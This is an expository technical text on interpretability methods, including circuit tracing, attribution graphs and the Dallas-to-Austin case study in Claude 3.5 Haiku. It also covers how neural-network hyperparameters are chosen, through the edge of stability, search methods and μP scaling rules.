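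Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. A feature that matters over many layers can then appear once, which makes the circuits simpler. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the score. Even so, a copy that disagrees with the original half the time is too inaccurate to study in its place.

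For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy. They add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, and fix the attention patterns at the original model's values. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

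An attribution graph shows how the corrected copy reaches its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear:

contribution of feature s to feature t = strength of s × weight from s to t

If a feature has strength 2 and its weight to a later feature is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the later feature's input. The total input is the sum of all such contributions, so researchers can trace it back to its sources. The full graph of these contributions can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. An automatic procedure removes the less important nodes, typically keeping a tenth of all nodes and losing 20% of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and researchers group related ones by hand.

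In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to apply this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then its capital.

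In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut to the answer that skips the Texas step. The model seems to have used both routes at once, so there is no simple answer to whether it remembered or reasoned.

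The method gave Lindsey and colleagues "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. We therefore can't assume the model handles most prompts as tidily as the one about Dallas.

### Testing a circuit by changing it

An attribution graph describes the copy, so any conclusion it suggests about the original model is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by changing the original model's activations while it runs. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero, to see whether the behaviour depends on that component. In activation patching, they record a component's activation on one prompt and insert it while the model runs on another. Patching gives more specific evidence than ablation because it can show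 that the component carries the information the explanation assigns to it.

Lindsey and colleagues used a strong form of ablation that sets features to a negative multiple of their original strength. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the general capital features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the general capital features, the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

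For the patching test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is the most convincing result of the case study, because a memorised sentence about Dallas wouldn't explain why changing an intermediate feature produces the capital of another state.

Lindsey and colleagues held the early layers at chosen values during the intervention, so some of the changes they predicted within those layers were bound to appear. They therefore treated the effect on the model's final output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which left less room to fit the explanation to the result.

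Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found that it uses parallel paths. One works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, while others estimate the approximate size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which looks like the right tens digit with the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. These tests suggest that the last digit has its own path, but the trace doesn't fully predict how the model responds when features are suppressed.

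A larger gap is that the method does not explain attention. It takes the attention patterns from the original model, so it can show what information moved between words but not why. In another trace, the model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" had almost no effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly influenced attention, which the method leaves out. Separate evidence shows that even a circuit that passes all these tests can misdescribe the network.

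### What the programme assumes

These methods depend on networks having a certain structure, and a basic assumption is that features are directions whose effects scale and add. Doubling a feature's strength doubles its effect on the activations, and two features together have the sum of their separate effects. Researchers have supported this assumption by repeatedly changing models' behaviour in the intended way by adding a single direction to their activations. Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, and consider the assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings. According to a note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, most of this work could adapt to features that need several dimensions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, but researchers would have to start again if features didn't scale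 and add at all.

Circuit researchers also assume locality, meaning that a small part of the network produces most of a given behaviour. Facts often don't fit this assumption well. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the way the model stored it was still readable.

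A related assumption, sparsity, is that only a few features matter at any one time. In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, around a hundred features are active for each token, out of as many as 30 million. But transcoders are trained to use few features, so the low number is partly a result of that training. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. In one open language model, removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations under study raised the loss by only 2.9%.

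Finally, an explanation of a whole network has to be built from explanations of its parts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to go beyond single prompts by reading the weights between features directly. Many of the largest weights connected features that are never active together, so those connections never affect the model's behaviour. The connections made more sense once the researchers accounted for how often each pair of features was active together, but the corrected values depended heavily on those statistics. So far, combining explanations of parts has worked better for single prompts than for a whole network.

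### Complete explanations or useful tools

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the field's original aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. It argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

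Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up reverse-engineering trained networks as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team says it now works on particular safety problems and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading the reasoning it writes out, and developing new methods only when these fail. According to a summary by the podcast host Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

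The two camps would judge the Dallas trace by different standards. A researcher who wants a complete explanation would ask how much of the computation the graph leaves out, which is most of it. A pragmatic researcher would ask whether the graph helped with a task that simpler methods couldn't do. Changing the model's answer to "Sacramento" confirms a mechanism, but it doesn't show that the graph helped with such a task.

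The pragmatic turn came before the 2026 work on readable neurons. Cammarata, who had been pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability, now thinks its outlook may be far better than it seemed, because researchers may be able to study a network's own neurons instead of an imperfect copy.

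## Why training settings are found by trial and error

Developers mostly choose the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters for training a network by experiment. The reason to expect this to continue is that training keeps changing the quantities they would need to calculate good settings in advance.

### The largest stable learning rate

Take a loss with a single weight, L(w) = ½λw², where λ is the curvature, or how strongly the loss bends upwards. Its slope is λw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives:

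w(new) = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Suppose λ = 100 and w starts at 1. The minimum is at 0.

| Learning rate | Each step multiplies w by | w after 10 steps | w after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.020 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

Training converges only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so the learning rate must be below 2/λ, or 0.02 here. Above that, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous step did.

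With many weights, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, sets the limit on the learning rate, but the flatter directions determine how long training takes. If a second direction has a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.019 shrinks the error in that direction by 1.9% per step, so removing 99% of the error takes about 240 steps. With a learning rate of 0.0019, it would take about 2,400. Developers therefore want a learning rate close to the limit but below it. If the loss of a neural network were a bowl of fixed shape, they could measure its sharpness once and calculate the learning rate from that.

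### The edge of stability

In a real network, the sharpness changes as the weights change. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tracked it while training many kinds of network in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They used the whole training set for every step, which removes the noise of random batches. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it stayed there or just above for most of the remaining training. The loss then went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

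In one run the learning rate was 0.01, so the threshold was 200. When the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, as in the last row of the table, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. In a fixed bowl the loss would have kept rising, but here it soon started falling again.

Another of their networks, an image classifier called VGG, shows how little measuring sharpness helps in choosing the learning rate. Its sharpness was 6.3 at the start of training, which suggests that any rate below 2/6.3, or about 0.32, is safe. When the researchers followed the training path in extremely small steps, the sharpness peaked at 2,227.6, which lowers the limit to 0.0009. Training at that rate would take at least 16,622 steps, yet the network trained successfully in 329 steps at a rate of 0.16. The first limit is about twice the rate that worked, and the second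 is almost 180 times smaller than it.

Measuring the sharpness continually doesn't solve the problem either. A traditional rule sets the learning rate at each step to one divided by the current sharpness. Cohen and colleagues tried this, and it did much worse than a fixed rate of one divided by the initial sharpness. In another run, they waited until training had reached the edge and then cut the learning rate by a third, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new threshold. So the right learning rate depends on the sharpness, which itself changes with the learning rate.

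Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) explain in *Self-Stabilization* why training does not diverge at the edge of stability. The loss surface resembles a valley that narrows towards one end, and progressive sharpening carries the weights towards that end. When the valley becomes too narrow for the step size, the weights bounce between its walls, higher each time. High on either wall, the downhill direction points partly back towards the wide end. The sideways movements roughly cancel, but the backward movements add up and carry the weights to a wider part of the valley. There the bounces shrink, and the cycle starts again.

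A loss with two weights is enough to show the feedback. Let L = ½sw² − as, where s is both a weight and the curvature in the direction of w, and a is a constant that makes s tend to rise. Gradient descent changes s as follows:

s(new) = s + η(a − ½w²)

With a = ½, the curvature rises while w is between −1 and 1 and falls while w is outside that range.

Damian and colleagues conclude that gradient descent behaves roughly as if it were minimising the loss only among weights whose sharpness is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The learning rate therefore influences which solution training reaches, as well as how fast it gets there.

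Their analysis assumes progressive sharpening rather than explaining it. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) derived equations that accurately predict the smoothed path of training when every step uses the whole dataset, but they say that progressive sharpening is still unexplained. It also doesn't always happen. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained small image classifiers with ten optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight updates) at learning rates from one ten-millionth to one. At low rates, the sharpness ended lower than it began. Theory now explains fairly well why the sharpness stops near 2/η, but to choose a learning rate in advance we would also need to know whether and when the sharpness will reach that level.

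Language models train on random batches, usually with an optimiser called AdamW that adapts the step size for each weight. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined over 3,000 saved states from more than 100 training runs of models with up to 787 million parameters. At each state, they replaced the loss with a simple bowl-shaped function of the same local shape and simulated training on it at various learning rates. In one example, the simulated training was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but not at 1.2 times. They found that training was often this close to becoming unstable, but not when the batches were small or the learning rate had dropped far enough.

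They had to correct the bowls first, because the loss bends downwards in some directions. There the curvature λ is negative and the multiplier 1 − ηλ is above 1, so the simple calculation predicts that training will diverge at every learning rate, although the real runs were stable. Training also continued at a peak learning rate of 0.04, about ten times the estimated limit, but it ended with a higher loss, so a developer can't rule out a bad setting just because the run didn't crash.

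### Settings that depend on each other

The best learning rate depends on other settings, which makes it harder to tune. A developer who changes the momentum, for example, has to reconsider the learning rate too. With the usual form of momentum set to 0.9, a steady gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step as it would without momentum (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). Lee and Lee found that at low learning rates, different optimisers gave almost the same results once they corrected for this factor. But momentum also changes the sharpness at which training becomes unstable. For this form, Cohen and colleagues give the limit as (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the momentum and η is the learning rate, so a momentum of 0.9 raises it from 2/η to 3.8/η.

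The batch size matters because small batches, like high learning rates, steer training towards regions of lower sharpness. With random batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle at one value, and when it does, no formula predicts that value from the settings. When Cai and colleagues compared batch sizes, they also adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay and one of AdamW's averaging settings to avoid comparing well-tuned runs with badly tuned ones.

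In AdamW, the learning rate also multiplies the weight decay. If the decay is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.001, each step shrinks every weight by 0.01%, which alone would halve the weights in about 6,900 steps. Halving the learning rate doubles that time, even if the weight decay setting stays the same. A schedule that lowers the learning rate during training therefore also weakens the shrinkage. The schedule can also take training away from the edge of stability. Cai and colleagues found that training could return to the edge after a modest drop in the learning rate but did not after a large one.

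Because the settings interact, tuning one at a time can miss the best combination. Testing six settings separately, with five values each, takes at most 30 runs, but testing every combination takes 5⁶ = 15,625 runs, which is far too many for a large model.

Researchers therefore tune smaller models, on shorter runs, over fewer combinations. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports training 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, and says that testing every combination of settings would still have taken too much compute. The study tuned models of 124 million and 720 million parameters on limited amounts of text, then kept the same settings for longer runs. This assumes that the best settings don't change much with the length of the run. They can also change with model size, a separate problem that rules such as the maximal update parametrization (μP)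 are meant to address.

### Ways of searching

A grid search chooses a few values for each setting and tries every combination. A random search draws each setting at random from a range, which is usually better when only a few settings matter. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, illustrate this with nine runs and two settings, only one of which affects the result. A three-by-three grid tries only three values of the important setting, three times each, while nine random runs try nine values. With six settings the grid is even coarser, because 60 runs allow only about two values per setting (*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, 2026).

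Bergstra and Bengio found that the settings that matter vary even between similar tasks, which makes it hard to design a grid around them in advance. They tuned seven settings of small networks on eight sets of images, mostly distorted digits and simple shapes. Between one and four settings mattered, depending on the images. The learning rate always did, but the others changed. Eight runs with randomly chosen settings did at least as well as earlier grid searches that averaged 100 runs.

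The number of random runs we need depends on how many settings matter, not on the total number of settings. Suppose a run succeeds whenever every important setting is in the better half of its range. We then need 11 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success if two settings matter, and 191 if six do, according to a formula in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024). On a harder problem with 32 settings, random search matched experts' careful mixture of manual and grid search on four of seven data sets, did better on one and did worse on two.

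Random search ignores the results of earlier runs. Bayesian optimisation uses them to predict how untried settings will perform and to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It then often picks the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, a criterion that *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* applied to neural networks. Suppose the best loss so far is 3.00. One candidate is certain to give 2.98, an improvement of 0.02. Another is equally likely to give 2.90 or 3.20. Its average loss is worse than the current best, but a worse result counts as zero improvement, so an even chance of improving by 0.10 gives an expected improvement of 0.05. The method therefore tries the second candidate first. However, Bayesian optimisation has to wait for results before it can choose well, while any number of random runs can take place at once.

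Language models can now do some of this tuning. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) compares a tuner that uses a language model with a common Bayesian-style method on one training problem. The language-model tuner reached a loss of 0.9780 on its tenth run, while the Bayesian-style method's best was 0.9808, on its twenty-second run out of 30. A single comparison can't establish which is better in general. Even if language-model tuners reliably need fewer runs, they still have to train models to find out which settings work.

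### The fractal boundary

All these methods work best if similar settings give similar results. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) found a region where they don't. The experiment used a tiny network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights, and a separate learning rate for each of its two layers. Each point on a map represented one pair of learning rates, colored blue if training converged and red if it diverged. All runs used the same starting weights and data. A single map contained 4,096 × 4,096 points, or nearly 17 million training runs.

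Sohl-Dickstein magnified the border between red and blue about 50 times in succession, doubling the scale each time, and kept finding new detail over more than ten powers of ten. Two working settings that are almost identical can therefore have a failing one between them. The result held with two kinds of nonlinear neuron, with purely linear ones, with small random batches, with a single training example, and with a setting for the initial weights in place of one of the learning rates. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives the range of fractal dimensions as 1.17 to 1.98. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2, so some of these borders were extremely crinkled.

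The fractal boundary between settings that train successfully and settings that fail need not come from anything specific to neural networks. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss can produce one, provided the ripple is strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

For most tuning, the fractal border matters less than the edge of stability. The fractal structure appeared only at the border, in regions that Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand, and some stretches of the border can't be fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is almost zero, only the second layer learns, which is ordinary linear regression. A developer who stays well inside the blue region won't encounter the fractal detail. Programs that tune settings by following a gradient are more affected because, as Sohl-Dickstein notes,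 the best settings are typically close to instability and such programs move towards it.

### Alchemy and unequal tuning

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in an award talk at NIPS, a leading conference in the field. He complained that researchers relied on techniques that worked but that nobody understood. Yann LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought that demanding theory could do harm, because researchers had already neglected neural networks for more than ten years, partly because the networks lacked mathematical guarantees.

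They disagreed less than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted that alchemical methods were important and asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would help newcomers learn. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up to the talk, says that the talk's call for rigour meant better experiments more than additional theory. It also corrects one of the talk's examples of unstable training, which came from a software bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1.

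LeCun's history is a good defence of using methods before anyone understands them, but it doesn't show that anyone eventually will. Simon and colleagues, who also cite the steam engine, expect that understanding to come, but they wrote in 2026 that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. According to the follow-up, developers adjust their models until the existing optimisers can train them. A new optimiser may do badly on models adjusted this way, even if it would have been the better choice from the start.

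Rahimi's request for better experiments is hard to dispute, because uneven tuning can decide the result of a comparison. Suppose two optimisers are equally good and their results vary only with the settings. If researchers try 50 random settings for the new optimiser and five for the old one, the best of the 55 results will come from the new one 91% of the time. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) reversed or erased published rankings by tuning more settings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) name unequal tuning as one reason AdamW's rivals have looked better than they are.

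Researchers can give every optimiser the same number of trials, but they still have to decide which values to search. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gave each optimiser 50 or 100 trials, depending on the data set, in runs a fifth of the full length, then retrained the best version three times in full. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) gave AdamW 20 trials in a narrow range of settings and 20 in a wider range that contained the narrow one, and the results differed. Both ranges were reasonable, so two research groups could each tune fairly by their own standards and still rank the same optimisers differently.

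## The case that settings can be predicted from theory and small models

Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training to replace much of this trial-and-error tuning. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how weights change during training, much as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. It would predict summary quantities such as the loss and the sharpness, not the value of every weight.

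They compare hyperparameters to the constants in a physical system. Engineers can't easily solve for the path of turbulent water, but they can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent from the Reynolds number, which combines the pipe's diameter with the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. Simon and colleagues claim that theorists can similarly separate hyperparameters from one another, understand what each one does, and perhaps eliminate some of them. For example, they split the learning rate into two parts:

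learning rate = η₀ × widthᶜ

The exponent c comes from theory. The developer still has to find η₀ by experiment, but can do so on a small network and then reuse the value on a large one, a method called hyperparameter transfer.

### Why the learning rate should fall with width

In an ordinary network, the best learning rate depends on the width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that this rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192 in an image classifier with two hidden layers. The maximal update parametrization (μP) is a set of rules for keeping the best settings the same at every width.

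Its main rule follows from how sums grow. A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of n inputs, each of size about 1. Before training, the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Initial weights of size 1/√n therefore give a sum of size about 1 at any width.

The changes made by training don't cancel in this way. The slope for each weight is the neuron's error signal multiplied by the input to that weight. If the output needs to rise, training raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers those on negative inputs, so all n changes push the output up. The Adam optimiser, of which AdamW is a variant, divides each slope by its recent typical size, so each weight moves by about η per step however steep the slope is. One step therefore changes the output by about ηn, so η has to shrink as 1/n to keep this change the same size as n grows.

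Suppose a learning rate of 0.001 works best for a small proxy model of width 256, and the target model is 32 times as wide, at 8,192.

| Network | Size of initial weights | Hidden-layer learning rate | Change in a neuron's output per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, width 256 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| Target, same rate | 0.011 | 0.001 | 8.2 |
| Target, rate divided by 32 | 0.011 | 0.000031 | 0.26 |

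At the original rate, one step would change the neuron's output by about eight times its normal size. Dividing the rate by 32 makes the change the same size as in the proxy. These figures are for the input that produced the update. The change is smaller for other inputs, but it still grows with n if their activations are correlated with the first input's.

Only the layers that gain inputs as the network widens should have their learning rates divided by 32. The first layer of a digit classifier always takes 784 pixels, so its rate under Adam should stay the same. In a language model, a lower rate would leave the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input, almost untrained. The output layer does gain inputs, so its rate also falls as 1/n, and its initial weights shrink as 1/n instead of 1/√n. In an ordinary wide network with one learning rate, that rate can't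 suit every layer, so the network can do worse than a μP network even after careful tuning. Lavie and colleagues also give a rule for weight decay. In this example, it multiplies the hidden-layer setting by 32 to offset the lower learning rate, so each step still shrinks the weights by the same proportion.

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives μP from a single condition that applies to many optimisers. For each layer, the spectral norms of the initial weights and of each update should be proportional to √(outputs/inputs). The spectral norm of a table of weights is the largest factor by which the table can stretch a list of numbers. In a hidden layer with n inputs and n outputs, both norms should therefore stay constant as n grows. A random table with entries of size s has a norm of about 2s√n, so s should shrink as 1/√n. An update with entries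 of size η, aligned with the inputs, has a norm of ηn, so η should shrink as 1/n.

The same rules can help developers debug a large model. When a network of width 8,192 diverged during training, *Tensor Programs V* reproduced the failure at width 256 by translating the network's settings. It traced the failure to attention scores that had grown too large, and later confirmed the same cause in the large network.

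### The limit in which hidden layers stop learning

Theorists look for rules like these by asking what happens as the width grows without limit. The answer depends on the size of the output weights. Suppose the output is f = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, and a training step moves every hidden activation hᵢ by a small amount ε in the direction that raises f.

If the output weights aᵢ have size 1/√n, f rises by n × ε/√n = ε√n. To raise f by 1, each activation needs to move only 1/√n, which is 0.06 at width 256 and 0.001 at width one million. In the limit of infinite width, the hidden activations don't change, although the output still learns. If the output weights have size 1/n instead, f rises by only ε, so the activations have to move by about 1 at any width.

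Researchers call the first kind of learning lazy and the second rich. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of 200 hidden neurons that learns to imitate a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the smaller network's three directions. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights barely moved, even though the loss fell.

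A lazy network behaves like a linear regression on a fixed set of functions of the input, determined by its starting weights. Theorists can solve this case exactly, but the solution often overestimates how much data a real network needs. It is also a poor basis for hyperparameter transfer. For Word2Vec, a method of learning representations of words, the lazy limit learns nothing useful, so hyperparameters have no effect in that limit, although they matter in networks of ordinary size.

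The change in hidden activations is often called feature learning, but it doesn't make a network interpretable. Yang and colleagues point out that their definition requires only that activations change substantially, while other researchers use the term for learning interpretable features.

In a broad class of scaling rules, every stable, nontrivial rule leads to either a lazy or a rich limit. μP is the only rich rule under which every layer changes as much as it can without diverging. Under the others, some weights effectively stay at their starting values in the limit, so their learning rates stop mattering.

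This argument concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't explain why small proxies work. A proxy has to be wide enough for its best settings to match the target's, but if its loss also matched, there would be no reason to train the target. *Tensor Programs V* found that, as width grows, the best settings converge much sooner than the loss. The paper used this to tune a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a 40-million-parameter one, but left the reason as an open question. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics settle quickly as width grows and roughly determine the best settings. Lavie and colleagues say that a width of about 500 is often enough, but that μP sometimes misses the best settings.

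### Extending the rules to depth

In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total h. Adding more layers could make the total too large, so theorists scale down each contribution according to the number of layers L:

h(new) = h + F(h)/L^α

At the start of training, the contributions are random relative to each other and their sum grows as √L, so α has to be at least ½. *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023) combined μP with α = ½ and transferred learning rates across width and depth in image models. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) found a unique best rule for networks whose blocks each have one layer. It also found fundamental limitations when the blocks have more layers, as they do in transformers, the networks behind most language models.

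Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for α = 1. Their reasoning is easiest to follow in a block with two weights, which adds w₂w₁h/L^α to the total. If training changes both weights by d, the block's contribution changes by:

h × [(w₁ + w₂)d + d²]/L^α

All L blocks together should change the total by about 1, so each should contribute about 1/L. With α = ½, this requires d to shrink as 1/√L. The d² term then shrinks faster than the other term, and at 100 layers it is only about a tenth the size of the other. Each block's output becomes almost linear in its weights, which is lazy learning again, this time caused by depth. A shallow network, where the d² term still matters, is a poor guide to a deep one. With α = 1, d can stay the same size at any depth, so the two terms keep the same proportions.

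Dey and colleagues call the version with α = 1 CompleteP. With AdamW, its main learning rate doesn't change with depth. In language models with 2 to 128 layers, CompleteP was the only rule they tried that kept the best learning rate and initial scale stable. This is good evidence for α = 1 in transformers, although Simon and colleagues say it isn't yet clear which limit is more important to study.

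Other assumptions lead to a different rule. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much one step changes the activations at initialisation, averaged over the layers. The mean squared change grows as η²L³, where η is the learning rate and L is the depth, so the learning rate must fall as L^(−3/2) to keep the change constant. Doubling the depth then divides the rate by about 2.8. This need not contradict CompleteP, because Wu and colleagues mainly study plain stochastic gradient descent, and where layers add to a running total, they make the initial weights smaller instead of permanently scaling down each layer's output. The correct way to change the learning rate with depth depends on how the rest of the network scales. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) looks for one condition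 that would cover both width and depth.

### Scaling the learning rate with the batch size

For stochastic gradient descent, the usual rule is to double the learning rate when the batch size doubles. Suppose we take two steps with learning rate η on separate batches of 256 images, with gradients g₁ and g₂. If the first step barely affects the second gradient, the two steps move the weights by η(g₁ + g₂). A single step on all 512 images uses the average gradient, (g₁ + g₂)/2, so it needs a learning rate of 2η to move the weights equally far. Doubling both also keeps the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant, which keeps the amount of noise in training roughly the same.

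For Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. If the batch becomes four times as large, training takes a quarter as many steps to get through the same data, so each step has to make four times as much progress. Averaging over four times as many examples halves the noise in the gradient. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which also halves when the gradient is mostly noise, so the useful part of each step doubles. Doubling the learning rate provides the other factor of two.

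Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived the square-root rule by approximating training as a continuous process with random noise, and confirmed it in experiments on images and language. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a range of possible rules, and the square-root rule applies in one particular regime. *Extending μP* (2026) notes that μP assumes the batch size stays fixed as the network widens, so developers who increase both have to add one of these batch-size rules as a heuristic.

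Neither rule makes ever-larger batches worthwhile. Once a batch is large enough to give an accurate gradient, more examples barely improve it. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) describes this with the critical batch size, B_crit:

steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + B/B_crit)

Here B is the batch size. If B_crit is 1,000 and training needs at least 10,000 steps, the trade-off is as follows.

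| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Going from 100 to 1,000 cuts the steps by more than 80% and nearly doubles the computation. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the steps by only 45% and uses 5.5 times as much computation.

Developers can estimate the critical batch size, B_crit, from the gradient noise scale, which compares how much gradients vary between examples with the size of the average gradient. In the 2018 experiments, this predicted B_crit to within about a factor of ten, across tasks where B_crit ranged from 20 to over 10 million. That is accurate enough to help a developer choose between batch sizes of 1,000 and 100,000, but not between 1,000 and 2,000. The noise scale can also change considerably during a training run, so the best batch size may change too.

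### What the learning rate does

The rules so far describe how to change a learning rate that already works. Research on the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers near 2/η, explains more clearly how the learning rate affects the path of training.

The two-weight loss from the previous section, L = ½sw² − as, shows the main idea. Its slope with respect to the curvature s is ½w² − a. At the edge of stability, w oscillates around zero, so its average is zero but the average of w², which we call σ², is positive. The average slope is therefore ½σ² − a, and the ½σ² term pushes the curvature down. Replacing w with its average would drop this term, leaving a slope of −a, and s would keep rising.

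The same push appears in the equations that Cohen and colleagues derived for the smoothed path of training on the full dataset. With one unstable direction, that path at each moment goes downhill on:

loss + ½σ² × sharpness

The second term is a curvature penalty. σ² takes whatever value stops the sharpness from rising above 2/η, so nobody has to choose it. In the two-weight example, s stays constant when σ² = 2a. When the sharpness is below 2/η, the swings die out, the penalty disappears and training follows the path it would take with extremely small steps.

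In full-batch gradient descent, the learning rate therefore sets a limit on the sharpness. Simon and colleagues conclude that theorists can mostly study the smooth path instead of every step. Developers can't yet use this limit to choose a learning rate, because nobody knows in general which sharpness limit produces the best network. For random batches, theorists have similar results only in more specialised settings.

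### Fitting a formula to small runs

Developers can also predict settings without a theory of training. They train small models of several sizes on several amounts of data, find the best learning rate for each combination, and fit a formula such as:

best learning rate = c × Nᵃ × Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a linear equation, so ordinary regression gives c, a and b. Developers then put the large model's N and D into the formula. They can fit the best batch size in the same way.

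This method can include the amount of data, whereas Dey and colleagues derived their depth rule for a fixed number of tokens. The method's main weakness is that small measurement errors grow when developers extrapolate. Suppose the best rate is 0.002 for a model with 100 million parameters and 0.001 for one with a billion, on the same data. Each tenfold increase in size halves the rate, so the prediction for 100 billion parameters is 0.00025. If the second measurement had been 0.0012, the prediction would be 0.00043, or 73% higher. The fitted numbers may also stop applying when the architecture, optimiser or schedule changes, and developers can't tell from the formula when this has happened.

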